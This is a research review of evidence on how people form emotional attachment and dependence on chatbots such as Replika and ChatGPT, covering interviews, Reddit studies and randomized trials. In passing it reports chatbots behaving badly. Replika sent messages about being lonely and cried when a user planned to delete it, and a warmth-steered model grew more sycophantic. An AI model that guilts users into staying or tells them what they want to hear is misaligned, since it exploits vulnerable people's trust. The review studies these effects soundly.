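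Much of the wider research mixes attachment with dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) reviews work on problematic AI use, including a study that defines addiction to generative AI partly as "excessive attachment" and another that treats feeling incomplete without AI as a sign of an emotional bond. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) repeats Tran and colleagues' concern that addiction-style questionnaires confuse emotional dependence with needing a tool, and adds that questionnaires about emotional bonds don't measure signs of dependence. Somebody could score high on either kind of questionnaire without being both attached and dependent.

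Other researchers doubt that addiction is the right concept. In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues (2025) counted at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction. They argue that new technologies have repeatedly set off moral panics, and that there isn't enough evidence that heavy ChatGPT use disrupts people's lives the way an addiction does. Their argument is about ChatGPT in general, so it doesn't rule out serious problems among a smaller group of companion chatbot users. One of Xie and Pentina's respondents said that the time he spent with his chatbot was harming his real life, which is a problem whether or not it is called addiction.

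"Attachment" seems a fair word for what some Replika users feel, particularly those who seek comfort from one specific chatbot and would grieve if they lost it. Researchers have not shown that the word fits most users, or that a chatbot gives adults the sort of security a good parent gives a child.

### Feeling needed by the chatbot

Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, studied bonds with Replika that had become harmful. They searched a Reddit community about Replika for posts containing words such as "lonely", "therapist" or "panic attack", and analysed 582 posts written by 500 users between 2017 and 2021. They use "emotional dependence", a term from research on human couples, for an excessive attachment that someone maintains even though it hurts them.

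In their account, this dependence develops when a person needs support, Replika provides enough of it to help, and Replika also appears to have feelings and needs. Internet and gaming addictions have no real equivalent of this last condition. Gamblers, for example, don't usually think a slot machine would be lonely if they left.

Some Replika users felt guilty about how they treated their chatbot. The app often generated messages saying it was lonely or had missed them. One user worried about becoming "addicted" and, in the same post, felt guilty for not talking to the chatbot enough, imagining her waiting by her phone. Another felt "extreme guilt" for having "raised" a depressed Replika by being negative around it, and couldn't delete it because it was their best friend. When one user told their Replika that they planned to delete it, it "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked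 the forum how to cope with the guilt.

Laestadius and colleagues describe role-taking, in which users consider the chatbot's supposed point of view and sometimes put its needs first. Most of these users knew that Replika wasn't human. Xie and Pentina noticed a milder version in their interviews. Many people felt somewhat responsible for the chatbot's wellbeing and would comfort it when it apologised for a mistake.

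This is quite different from the one-sided relationships that Nikolajczyk and colleagues described, in which users took support and gave nothing back. Both patterns could occur in the same person. Someone may enjoy not having to look after a chatbot until it generates a message about being abandoned, and then feel responsible for it.

De Freitas explains users' sense of responsibility for a chatbot by distinguishing attachment, which leads people to seek comfort, from a caregiving system, which leads them to give it. A user who tries to stop would then lose a source of comfort and also seem to be deserting something in distress. He predicts that feeling responsible for a chatbot will help explain why some users spend less time with people, even after researchers account for how attached they are. If he is right, a questionnaire only about comfort would miss part of why people keep using chatbots.

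A chatbot's bad responses can also matter more to users who rely on it. Some users found Replika's inappropriate replies funny. But one who was close to self-harm wrote that they "needed" Replika because they had no "real people" to talk to, and that its unhelpful responses were making things worse.

More of the posts described negative or potentially harmful experiences (218) than positive ones (144), though some described both. These numbers are a poor guide to Replika users in general, because the researchers searched for words associated with distress, such as "panic attack", which contented users are less likely to write. Most posts also described a user's experience at only one point in time, so Laestadius and colleagues could not trace how dependence developed. The lonely users generally said they had been lonely before they found Replika. That is evidence against the idea that it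 made them lonely, but it doesn't show whether it later kept them lonely.

### Bonds that deepened and bonds that faded

Eom and Renner's interviews, first presented as *Intimate Strangers by Design*, are helpful because they include movement both toward and away from a relationship. The 20 participants, recruited from Reddit forums in November 2025, had used AI companions for four months to five years.

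One participant had created a character to teach him about the healthcare industry when he started a job in it. They talked every day, and the conversation began to stray from work. "At one point, I started calling her a friend", he said, and the relationship developed from there. Another participant tried a chatbot after seeing an advertisement for AI companionship and asked it for things like a cookie recipe. This "snowballed" until the participant was using Copilot, Grok and ChatGPT to help with their "emotional workload". Both started with a small task and kept finding other things to talk about, and neither seems to have decided to rely on a chatbot.

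Others came to need their chatbots less. One participant's conversations became less frequent and much less sexual after marriage, though some affection remained. "It's like a little zoo that lives in my computer", this person said, adding that checking up on it was still enjoyable. This resembles the stable stage in Skjuve and colleagues' model, in which people use the chatbot less but stay attached to it.

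In other cases the need seems to have gone. One participant used a dedicated therapy chat every day for six months to analyse social interactions, then deleted it after realising, "I can do it on my own". The same person still spoke warmly of a chatbot that "really understands you", so they had probably given up one use and kept another. Another participant found that they no longer needed to give the chatbot a persona to work through their feelings. A third was using Claude to get through a stressful period and planned to stop when it was over.

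Eom and Renner interpret these changes as a cycle in which people come to a chatbot with a need, and what they get from it changes what they need next. How the need changes may depend partly on what it was. Somebody who wants to understand why conversations with colleagues go badly can learn to do that and move on, but a need for company in the evening returns every day. One participant, who had been hurt in past relationships, valued her chatbot as a good companion "when, for me, there isn't anybody else here", and practice with a chatbot would not by itself change that.

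Twenty people are too few to show which direction is more common, and recruiting from forums with names like r/ILoveMyReplika probably favoured people who had kept using their chatbot.

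## Can practical use of a general-purpose assistant end in emotional reliance?

Vera (not her real name), a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts, started using AI in 2023 for small things, such as calculating the calories in her dogs' food or writing a little poem. In November 2025 she told Claude, a general-purpose assistant that she had customised and now calls Teddy, that she loved it, and it replied in kind. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she said, "it just kind of happened." Her husband works a lot, her friends and family live in another country, and she vents to the chatbot about her autoimmune disorder (Tait, 2026, *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*).

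One case is enough to show that emotional reliance can follow practical use, but not that the practical use caused it. Vera was ill and had little company, and she might have come to confide in a chatbot even if she had never owned a dog.

### How a task turns personal

In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) use the term "relational drift", taken from a paper by Wei, for a chatbot's gradual move from tool to adviser, confidant or quasi-therapist, which users often don't notice. They interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose assistants for emotional support, and most had started with tasks such as schoolwork, planning or looking things up. One couldn't remember how the emotional conversations had started, and noticed them only when wondering, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

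Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, compare the move from practical use to emotional reliance to making friends at work, where people collaborate for a while before one of them mentions something personal and gets a kind response. Their examples all begin with ordinary requests. A worker who wants help with a tense email vents about a colleague, someone drafting an apology to a partner reveals guilt about the fight, and a patient preparing questions for a doctor reveals how worried they are.

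In the email example, the worker has to explain why things are tense to get a good draft, so the task itself leads her to disclose something personal. The assistant generates a better email and adds that the situation sounds exhausting. She hadn't asked for sympathy, but she likes it, and she replies that it has been like this since March. The following week she doesn't have to explain who the colleague is, because the details are still in the conversation or in the assistant's stored memory, whereas a friend would need to hear the story from the beginning. Some weeks later, she opens the app after a bad meeting, although she has no email to write.

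Nothing in the app marks that last step, and the worker types into the same box as before. By contrast, a new Replika user has to choose a face and a name, and someone who wants a therapist has to book an appointment, so both know roughly what they are doing. Shi and colleagues want the law to require assistants to notify users when a conversation shifts from a task to emotional support. Such a notice might not change much, since Vecchione and colleagues found that people who recognised what was happening rarely stopped.

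Shi and colleagues also argue that a good experience changes where people look for support next time. They call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices influence later ones. Their evidence is a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers asked them at the start and the end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

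| Assigned topic | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

In this trial, people who talked to ChatGPT about personal matters reported becoming more willing to do so again. Those whose conversations were most like ordinary practical use hardly changed, but they may have had no chance to, because the researchers had told them to keep to impersonal topics. The trial therefore doesn't show how often people who are free to talk about anything move from practical tasks to discussing their feelings.

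Vecchione and colleagues can't answer that question either, because they recruited only people who already used a chatbot at least once a week for their mental or emotional health. This excluded anyone who used one only for practical tasks. Eight participants kept diaries for four weeks, but they had already moved from practical to emotional use by then, so the accounts of how that happened come from memory.

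Some of the 18 used the chatbot for much more than an occasional chat. One man developed a romance with a persona he had built and sometimes talked to it for hours. When he cut back, he noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" and thought of his use as an addiction. Others used the chatbot for conversations they thought too small to bring to a friend, which sounds more like reliance than dependence.

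### Unplanned relationships on Reddit

Shi and colleagues' claim that people typically stumble into emotional support relies on a study of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members, so the two papers are not independent evidence about how these relationships begin. For that study, *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 1,506 of the community's top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. They used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, to sort the posts into categories, including how the relationship had started.

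| How the relationship began | Share of all posts | Share of posts that gave a beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended, from productivity use | 6.6% | 40% |
| Unintended, from entertainment | 1.8% | 11% |
| Unintended, from curiosity | 1.5% | 9% |
| Unintended, other | 0.3% | 2% |
| Deliberate | 6.5% | 39% |
| Not stated | 83.3% | |

Overall, 10.2% of posts described an unintended beginning and 6.5% a deliberate one. Pataranutaporn and colleagues' conclusion that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally" is too strong, because five in six posts did not describe how the relationship began, and almost two in five of those that did described a deliberate search. Their overview also attributes the whole 10.2% to productivity use, but their breakdown attributes only 6.6% to it. That is about 100 posts, roughly as many as described deliberately looking for a companion.

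The sorting was also fairly rough. When the researchers repeated it with another model, GPT-5-nano, the two models agreed only moderately. For questions with a single answer, the average correlation was 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For questions that allowed several answers, the labels both models chose made up about half of all the labels either chose. These are averages over many questions, so agreement about beginnings could be better or worse. With only about 250 relevant posts, relatively few changed labels could narrow the gap between unintended and deliberate beginnings.

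Members also have a reason to say that they weren't looking for an AI partner. People often stress this when they introduce themselves to the community, and some add that they have friends, a family and a job they like. Pataranutaporn and colleagues interpret this partly as a way of showing that members are sensible people who happened to fall in love. Someone who had searched for "AI boyfriend" might well leave that out, particularly in a community that outsiders often abuse.

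Still, some of the stories are detailed enough to be believable. One member opened a ChatGPT account "to see what all the fuss was about", then began adding emoji, saying please and thank you, and using terms of endearment, and finally named the chatbot Edgar Bloom. Another spent several months on creative projects, problem-solving and poetry with a chatbot called Mac before any romance began. Both stories resemble that of Eom and Renner's interviewee whose lessons about the healthcare industry turned into a friendship. However, the Edgar Bloom story began with curiosity, so the attachment would count as unintended but not as the result of practical use.

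In the sorting, ChatGPT came up in 36.7% of posts, compared with 3.5% for Claude, 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. This is good evidence that people form romantic attachments to an assistant sold for other purposes. It is weak evidence on whether ChatGPT is more likely than Replika to produce them, because ChatGPT has many times more users and Replika's users have their own Reddit communities. Using ChatGPT also doesn't mean that someone started with a practical task, since a person who wants an AI boyfriend may choose it because it is free, familiar and good at conversation.

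About 9.5% of posts acknowledged emotional dependency or addiction, while 71% mentioned no harm. These figures are not rates for people with AI partners, let alone for ChatGPT users, because the sample consisted of posts that a supportive community had voted to the top, and members who had quit unhappily were unlikely to have written them.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika

A fairer way to compare the two products is to recruit similar numbers of heavy users of each. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, who had all used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Participants ranked 16 roles the chatbot might play for them, with 16 as the most important.

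| Role | Average rank, ChatGPT | Average rank, Replika |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Adviser | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| Therapist | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Friend | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| Partner | 2.7 | 10.0 |

So even heavy users of ChatGPT mostly treat it as a tool, which is how it is sold. They reported much less love for it than Replika users did for Replika. But adviser ranked high as a role for both chatbots, and advice could easily shift from practical to personal. Someone who asks about a job offer may soon be discussing whether to leave the city where their mother lives.

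Manoli and colleagues then interviewed 15 users of each chatbot. Thirteen of the 15 ChatGPT users used it mainly as a productivity tool or personal assistant, but about a third had also found emotional support in it or confided in it. A 23-year-old man in Germany began confiding in ChatGPT after he moved to a new city and felt isolated. He said he would hesitate to delete the app because it would feel like "killing it", although he doubted it was alive. A 37-year-old man in Spain started by asking for general medical advice after doctors diagnosed his son with a chronic condition, and came to use ChatGPT as "someone to whom [he] could confide".

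The father's story fits relational drift closely, since a question about a sick child is both practical and frightening. The young man's story fits less well, because he seems to have changed how he used ChatGPT when his life changed, as attachment theory would predict, and not because one disclosure led to another. In cases like his, practical use may matter mainly because a chatbot is already open when something goes wrong.

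Many of the ChatGPT users resisted emotional conversations. Some objected that an AI couldn't return their feelings, and others were anxious about "losing control" and becoming dependent. A 32-year-old woman in Nigeria did come to depend on ChatGPT, but for practical help rather than emotional support. She started with academic work and gradually used it for everything, until she felt lazy and unable to think for herself. This may well be a more common outcome of practical use than emotional reliance.

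About half of the Replika users interviewed moved in the opposite direction, adding practical tasks, such as help with writing or practising a language, to a mainly emotional relationship. Manoli and colleagues call this "fluid use", and argue that what people want from chatbots doesn't fit neatly into the categories used to market them. This is consistent with Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' finding that many Character.AI users whose main purpose wasn't companionship still described their chatbot as a companion.

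The two groups also had similar personalities on most measures, although Replika users were more depressed and less educated. Replika users were somewhat lonelier too, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. That result doesn't show that the groups were equally lonely, but the survey casts doubt on the idea that people who choose an assistant are a different sort of person, with no use for a confidant.

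### Motives and problematic use a year later

The interviews and Reddit posts all rely on people's recollections, but Suh and colleagues asked people about their motives and then measured their problematic use a year later. The 114 American adults in their study rated their motives in August 2024, just after taking part in a five-week trial of social and emotional AI use. Three statements covered practical motives, such as finding information or learning. Others covered entertainment, company, and escape from stress or responsibility. In August 2025 the same people answered the problematic-use questionnaire and questions about how often they used AI and for what.

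People with stronger motives of any of the four kinds reported more problematic use a year later. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis to estimate how much of this link came from using AI more often and how much from using it for emotional purposes.

| Motive in 2024 | Extra problematic use in 2025 | Share running through emotional use | Share running through frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
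| Company | 0.33 | 77% | 22% |
| Escape | 0.31 | 52% | 17% |
| Entertainment | 0.29 | 57% | 19% |
| Practical help | 0.20 | 94% | 39% |

The extra problematic use is measured in points on a scale from 1 to 5, for each standard deviation of motive. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ, so the first row compares people with an average wish for company to people who wanted it noticeably more. The two shares in each row are calculated separately, so they can add up to more than 100%. Suh and colleagues warn that such percentages are unstable in a small sample and useful only for seeing which route is larger.

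Surprisingly, people with stronger practical motives later had slightly more problematic use, but nearly all of that link disappeared when the researchers compared people who used AI for emotional purposes to the same extent. Wanting help with tasks therefore seems to have carried a risk mainly for people who also used AI to handle their feelings. How often people used AI also mattered, but less.

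This looks like relational drift, and Suh and colleagues describe it as a drift towards emotional use, but they didn't observe anyone drifting. They asked about emotional use only in 2025, in the same survey as problematic use. Someone who scored high on both might have started with tasks and moved on to feelings, or might have been using AI emotionally all along. Some people may also have lost control of their use first, then turned to the chatbot because they felt bad about it. The researchers acknowledge that they would need to measure emotional use repeatedly to tell these possibilities apart.

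A high practical score also doesn't mean that someone came only for practical help. Everyone was scored on all four motives, and nearly everyone scored high on the practical one, with an average of 3.44 out of 4. People with strong practical motives also tended to have stronger other motives, particularly entertainment. When the researchers analyzed all four motives together, none clearly predicted problematic use independently of the others, and the practical motive had the weakest link. The results may partly reflect general enthusiasm for AI. To test whether practical use leads to problems, it would be better to follow people who scored high on practical motives and lowest on company and escape.

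One of the two statements that measured emotional use, "to overcome certain difficulties", is so vague that someone who used the assistant only for practical problems, such as fixing a spreadsheet, could agree with it. However, the mediation result held when the researchers used each statement alone. It also held when they removed the question about relieving helplessness or anxiety from the problematic-use scale, so the overlap between the two questionnaires can't fully explain the result.

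Problematic use was low throughout, averaging 1.62 out of 5. Nobody averaged as high as 4, and nearly a quarter of participants disagreed with every statement. The study therefore compares people with hardly any problems to people with a few. The 35 members of the original group who didn't complete the follow-up were younger and more impulsive, and 74% had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. If people like that are more prone to problematic use, the study lost many of the participants most relevant to its question.

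One result suggests that emotional use does not readily cause lasting problems. During the trial, 69 of the 114 followed instructions to use a chatbot for social and emotional conversations, while the other 45 carried on as normal. A year later, the two groups' average scores for problematic use were 1.68 and 1.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, five weeks of assigned conversation may not have the same effect as returning repeatedly by choice, and a modest effect could go undetected in a sample this small.

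Suh and colleagues' main measure would barely detect a shift from practical use to emotional reliance if most people who make that shift end up like Marta, the invented nurse who relies on a chatbot without losing control of her use.

### Changes in people's chat logs

Chat histories can show a change in use that a single survey can't. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, asked 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and four European countries to request their chat histories from OpenAI and donate them. Each user had held at least 100 conversations, and the histories ran from December 2022 to January 2026. The users typed these messages before they knew of the study, so they couldn't have been performing for researchers.

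GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then labelled each exchange according to whether the person was treating ChatGPT as an assistant, an adviser or a companion. In May 2024, around 40% of participants treated it as a companion at least once a month, and by mid-2025 nearly 70% did. Companionship still made up a small share of the average person's exchanges, though it rose from 5.7% to 9.1%. AI companies have similarly reported that only a few per cent of all conversations involve emotional support.

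The increase from 40% to 70% is less dramatic than it sounds, because a person who sends more messages in a month is more likely to send at least one companionable one, even if the share of such messages stays the same. Participants also started using ChatGPT at different times, so newcomers may account for some of the rise. The companion label is broad, with role-play making up 43% of companion conversations and mental health 24%. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human raters only 72% of the time. These figures also don't measure whether anyone would have missed ChatGPT if it had gone.

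However, companion use began its steady rise after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of posts in a large Reddit community, found that posts about emotional engagement, such as using ChatGPT for mental health support or becoming attached to it, started to increase at about the same time. If people drifted into companion use only by slowly getting used to a chatbot, those who joined in different months should have changed in different months. A rise soon after a new release suggests that the product had changed as well.

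Karnam and colleagues found more direct signs of this. The share of ChatGPT's messages with humanlike language, such as "I am glad", rose from about 30% in mid-2024 to around 60% by the end of the period. The share of users' messages that addressed ChatGPT in a humanlike way stayed between 20% and 30%. So someone who had been asking it about the same kind of work problem since 2023 could have started getting friendlier replies without doing anything differently.

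## What happens when people are followed from their first conversations?

Researchers who recruit people before their first conversation and question them every week don't have to rely on hindsight, or on the accounts of only those who stayed. They can count the people who lose interest as well as those who get attached.

That still doesn't show what caused a change. Someone may grow closer to a chatbot in December because they are alone at Christmas. Random assignment deals with this by using something like a coin toss to decide who talks to a chatbot and who does something else. The two groups should start out about equally lonely and curious, and they go through the same December. If they differ in January, the chatbot is probably the cause.

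### When the novelty wears off

Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis, communication researchers at Tilburg University, made an early attempt to follow people from the first chat. They asked 118 people, mostly students, to get to know a chatbot called Mitsuku in seven five-minute conversations over three weeks. Mitsuku had won the Loebner Prize, a contest for human-like chatbots, four times. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants found Mitsuku less socially attractive and told it less about themselves as time went on, and at the end they didn't see it as a friend.

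In *Interview on chatbots* (van Zundert, 2019), Croes and Antheunis said that participants enjoyed meeting Mitsuku and were impressed by its knowledge, but most were disappointed after a few chats because it repeated itself, retained little from earlier conversations and sometimes produced replies that made no sense. It also kept reminding them that it was a robot.

The older technology explains much of this. *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (2022) analysed 60 of the same conversations. Mitsuku asked more questions than the participants did, and the more it asked, the more they disclosed. But it disclosed much less in return, and chatbots of that kind mostly followed scripts and could not refer back to earlier chats. A student who mentioned an exam on Monday might have found on Thursday that Mitsuku had no record of it, whereas a current companion chatbot would probably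 ask how the exam went.

Primitive technology can't fully explain why the students lost interest, though. In spring 2019, when Mitsuku was the reigning champion, Skjuve was interviewing people who had made friends with Replika, which was also primitive. Those people had chosen Replika and stayed with it, whereas the students had only agreed to take part in a study. If people lost interest only because the software was clumsy, a modern chatbot should keep its appeal.

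### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this on a much larger scale in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In spring 2025, they recruited a sample of 2,028 British adults that matched the census in age, gender and race, and asked them to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. These were everyone's first conversations with this chatbot, but about a third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year.

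The researchers wanted to vary how hard the chatbot tried to form a relationship. At the warm end, it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed an interest in the user's life. At the cold end, it was formal and impersonal. They avoided the simplest method, instructing a model to be friendly, because users can often undo such an instruction by typing "act more like a tool", which would have spoiled the experiment.

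They altered the model's internal activations instead. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it produces a word. Kirk and colleagues used several AI models to generate thousands of test conversations, with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding reply at each point. They then trained a further list of numbers, called a steering vector, so that adding it to the activations at one middle layer made the warm reply more likely, and subtracting it made the cold reply more likely. During the trial, the model ran with

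new activations = original activations + *λ* × steering vector

where *λ* (lambda) sets the dose. Each participant talked all month to one of five versions, with *λ* at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0, the model was simply Llama 3.1 70B, as its developer, Meta, had released it. In a preliminary study with 297 people, those who tried different versions rated them steadily warmer as *λ* rose, with hardly any loss of coherence. The vector also held up when simulated users demanded a change of manner. Their demands shifted the steered model's warmth by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, but they shifted models with written instructions by about four points.

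However, the vector also made the model more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear. In tests by Kirk and colleagues, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at *λ* = −1.5 to 89% at *λ* = 1.5, a slightly wider range of *λ* than in the trial. Participants may have liked the warm versions partly because those versions agreed with them more.

The study also randomly assigned participants to discuss their own lives or debate British policy, and to use a chatbot with or without access to summaries of earlier chats. Access to the summaries made little difference to most results. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later. They came from the same pool of volunteers, but people were not randomly assigned to one session or a month of sessions, so comparisons between those groups are weaker than comparisons between the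 warm and cold conditions.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking" something (enjoying it) from "wanting" it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a smoker who no longer enjoys cigarettes much may still go out in the rain to buy them. Kirk and colleagues looked for a milder version of this in people who talked to a warm chatbot.

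The researchers measured liking after every conversation by asking how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which people reported each Friday by rating their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The table shows how people who talked to the warm versions differed from those who talked to the cold ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

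| What people rated | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

People enjoyed the warm versions more but didn't find them more useful. After the first conversation, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people getting used to the cold versions, and the rest from people tiring of the warm ones. Novelty wears off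 even when the software works well, although these results don't resemble the disappointment with Mitsuku.

Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and a little faster with the warmer versions. But most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. They may have been reacting more to the ending than to a craving built up over the month. Some may also have been sorry to finish a paid study, since 93% said they had enjoyed it. Neither possibility explains why people with the warmer versions were sadder, because the study ended on the same terms for everyone.

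Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting, since someone can be sad that a television series has ended without feeling driven to watch it again. The intention to seek AI companionship is a closer measure. In the month-long group, it too was higher among people who had talked to warm versions, but in the single-session group, warmth made no clear difference to it. Kirk and colleagues conclude that repeated conversations matter. That is likely, but the timing also differed. The month-long group answered on their last day, while the others answered a month after their only session. An effect that fades within a month would produce the same results.

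The researchers also measured attachment by what participants did. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave or stay longer, without extra pay, to say goodbye. In the month-long group, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as in the single-session group, who had the same choice straight after their session. Overall, people with warm versions were no more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones. Many who had the coldest version also said goodbye, and 16% of them felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Some people may have said goodbye only to be polite, although those who said it were much sadder on average than those who didn't (66 points against 36).

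Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth (*λ* = 0.5) and were lower at *λ* = 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that gushes, or claims experiences it can't have had, makes people uncomfortable, much as an almost-human robot face does. They also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the median 2025 model was about as warm as their own at *λ* = 0.28. Ordinary assistants are already fairly close to the level at which people in this trial became most attached.

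The finding about feeling understood may best support their concern. Excitement fades in human friendships too, but friends usually come to understand each other better. Here, the feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warmer versions, while sadness at parting rose.

### One extra person in 23

These are all averages. To see how individuals changed, Kirk and colleagues fitted separate trends in liking and wanting for each participant, then grouped participants by whether each trend rose or fell.

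| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 45.2% |
| Down | Down | 18.1% |
| Up | Down | 13.8% |
| Down | Up | 23.0% |

They describe people in the last row as having signals of dependency formation. The 23.0% covers everyone in the month-long trial, including people who debated policy with the coldest version, so it doesn't mean that warm chatbots made nearly a quarter of users dependent. The sorting also ignores how large the changes were. Someone whose sadness rose from 5 to 8 out of 100 and whose liking fell from 80 to 79 would be in the last row, even though she hardly minded stopping.

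To estimate how much warmth added, the researchers used the "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who would have to encounter a risk for one more of them to suffer the harm:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

If 25% of people with a warm chatbot and 20% of people with a cold one had the dependency-like profile, the difference would be 5 percentage points, or one extra person in every 20. Kirk and colleagues' figure for warmth was one extra person in every 23, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. The rates in the last column of the next table are approximate, calculated from the odds ratios they published.

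| Comparison | Number needed to harm | Approximate share with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Warm or cold chatbot | 23 | 25% or 21% |
| Emotional or political topics | 23 | 25% or 21% |
| Warm chatbot and emotional topics, or cold chatbot and political topics | 11 | 27% or 18% |

The last comparison is closest to what a companion chatbot offers. About 27 of every 100 people who talked about their feelings with a warm chatbot would have the profile, compared with about 18 of every 100 who debated policy with a cold one. The combination of warmth and emotional talk would therefore account for only about 9 of the 27. Something else must explain the other 18 or so, such as chance fluctuations in their ratings or sadness that the study was ending.

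The estimate for warmth alone is quite uncertain. A rough calculation from the published significance test gives a plausible range from no extra people to about one in 12. The figure of 11 is more certain, with a range of about 7 to 34. Both estimates are relative to a chatbot that Kirk and colleagues deliberately made cold, so neither applies to someone who moves from an ordinary assistant to Replika. The "harm" is a pattern in people's ratings over four weeks, which needn't involve lost sleep, neglected work or failed attempts to stop.

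### A month of conversation and no gain in wellbeing

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether people gained something lasting, which would make their growing attachment less worrying. They used standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general wellbeing before and after the month, and people with warm versions ended up no better than people with cold ones. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way, so even a small average benefit is unlikely. Warm versions improved mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than cold ones, but this boost also shrank over the month.

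People who talked about their own lives finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, a difference of only 0.06 standard deviations. Emotional talk may not have hurt anyone, since compared with the single-session group, the policy debaters had improved a little and those who talked about their lives had stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations took time that people could have spent on something more useful.

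Comparing warm and cold chatbots can't show whether talking to a chatbot helps at all, because both could be equally good for people. Testing that requires a randomly assigned group that does something else. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 online volunteers, from the United States and elsewhere, to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing New York Times word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished. The two groups did not differ clearly in loneliness, in satisfaction with their social lives, or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

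Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people. However, the questions didn't specify whom people wanted to talk to, so some may have had Replika in mind.

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on a trial at the university in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. New students might seem ideal users for a chatbot friend, so this is fairly strong evidence against a general benefit, at least over two weeks.

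### Text, voice and time spent

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the main report on a 28-day trial of 981 ChatGPT users, run by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Shi and colleagues took their evidence on where people prefer to discuss personal issues from the same trial. The researchers varied the topic of conversation and randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice.

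The trial measured emotional dependence, including distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average after the first week was only 1.45. This was the first measurement, so the trial would have missed any increase in dependence during that week.

Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those who used either voice were slightly less emotionally dependent on it than those who used text, by about 0.1 points on the five-point scale. This is surprising if a more human-like chatbot should produce stronger bonds. Fang and colleagues found that people disclosed more in text, perhaps because typing is more private than speaking, and that ChatGPT's replies were more empathetic in text. The apparent advantage of voice faded among people who used it for longer each day.

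But comparing people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT may hide part of the voices' effect. People with the engaging voice used it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people using text. If an engaging voice keeps people talking and longer conversations make them more dependent, holding time constant removes that part of the effect.

In the best-known result, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier, less sociable, more emotionally dependent and with more problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This does not show that long conversations cause dependence, because the researchers randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and the topic, and people chose for themselves whether to continue past the required five minutes a day. For example, a man whose girlfriend leaves him in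 the second week may become lonelier and start talking to ChatGPT for half an hour a night, both because of the breakup. OpenAI's separate analysis of its usage logs also cannot establish whether heavy use causes these problems.

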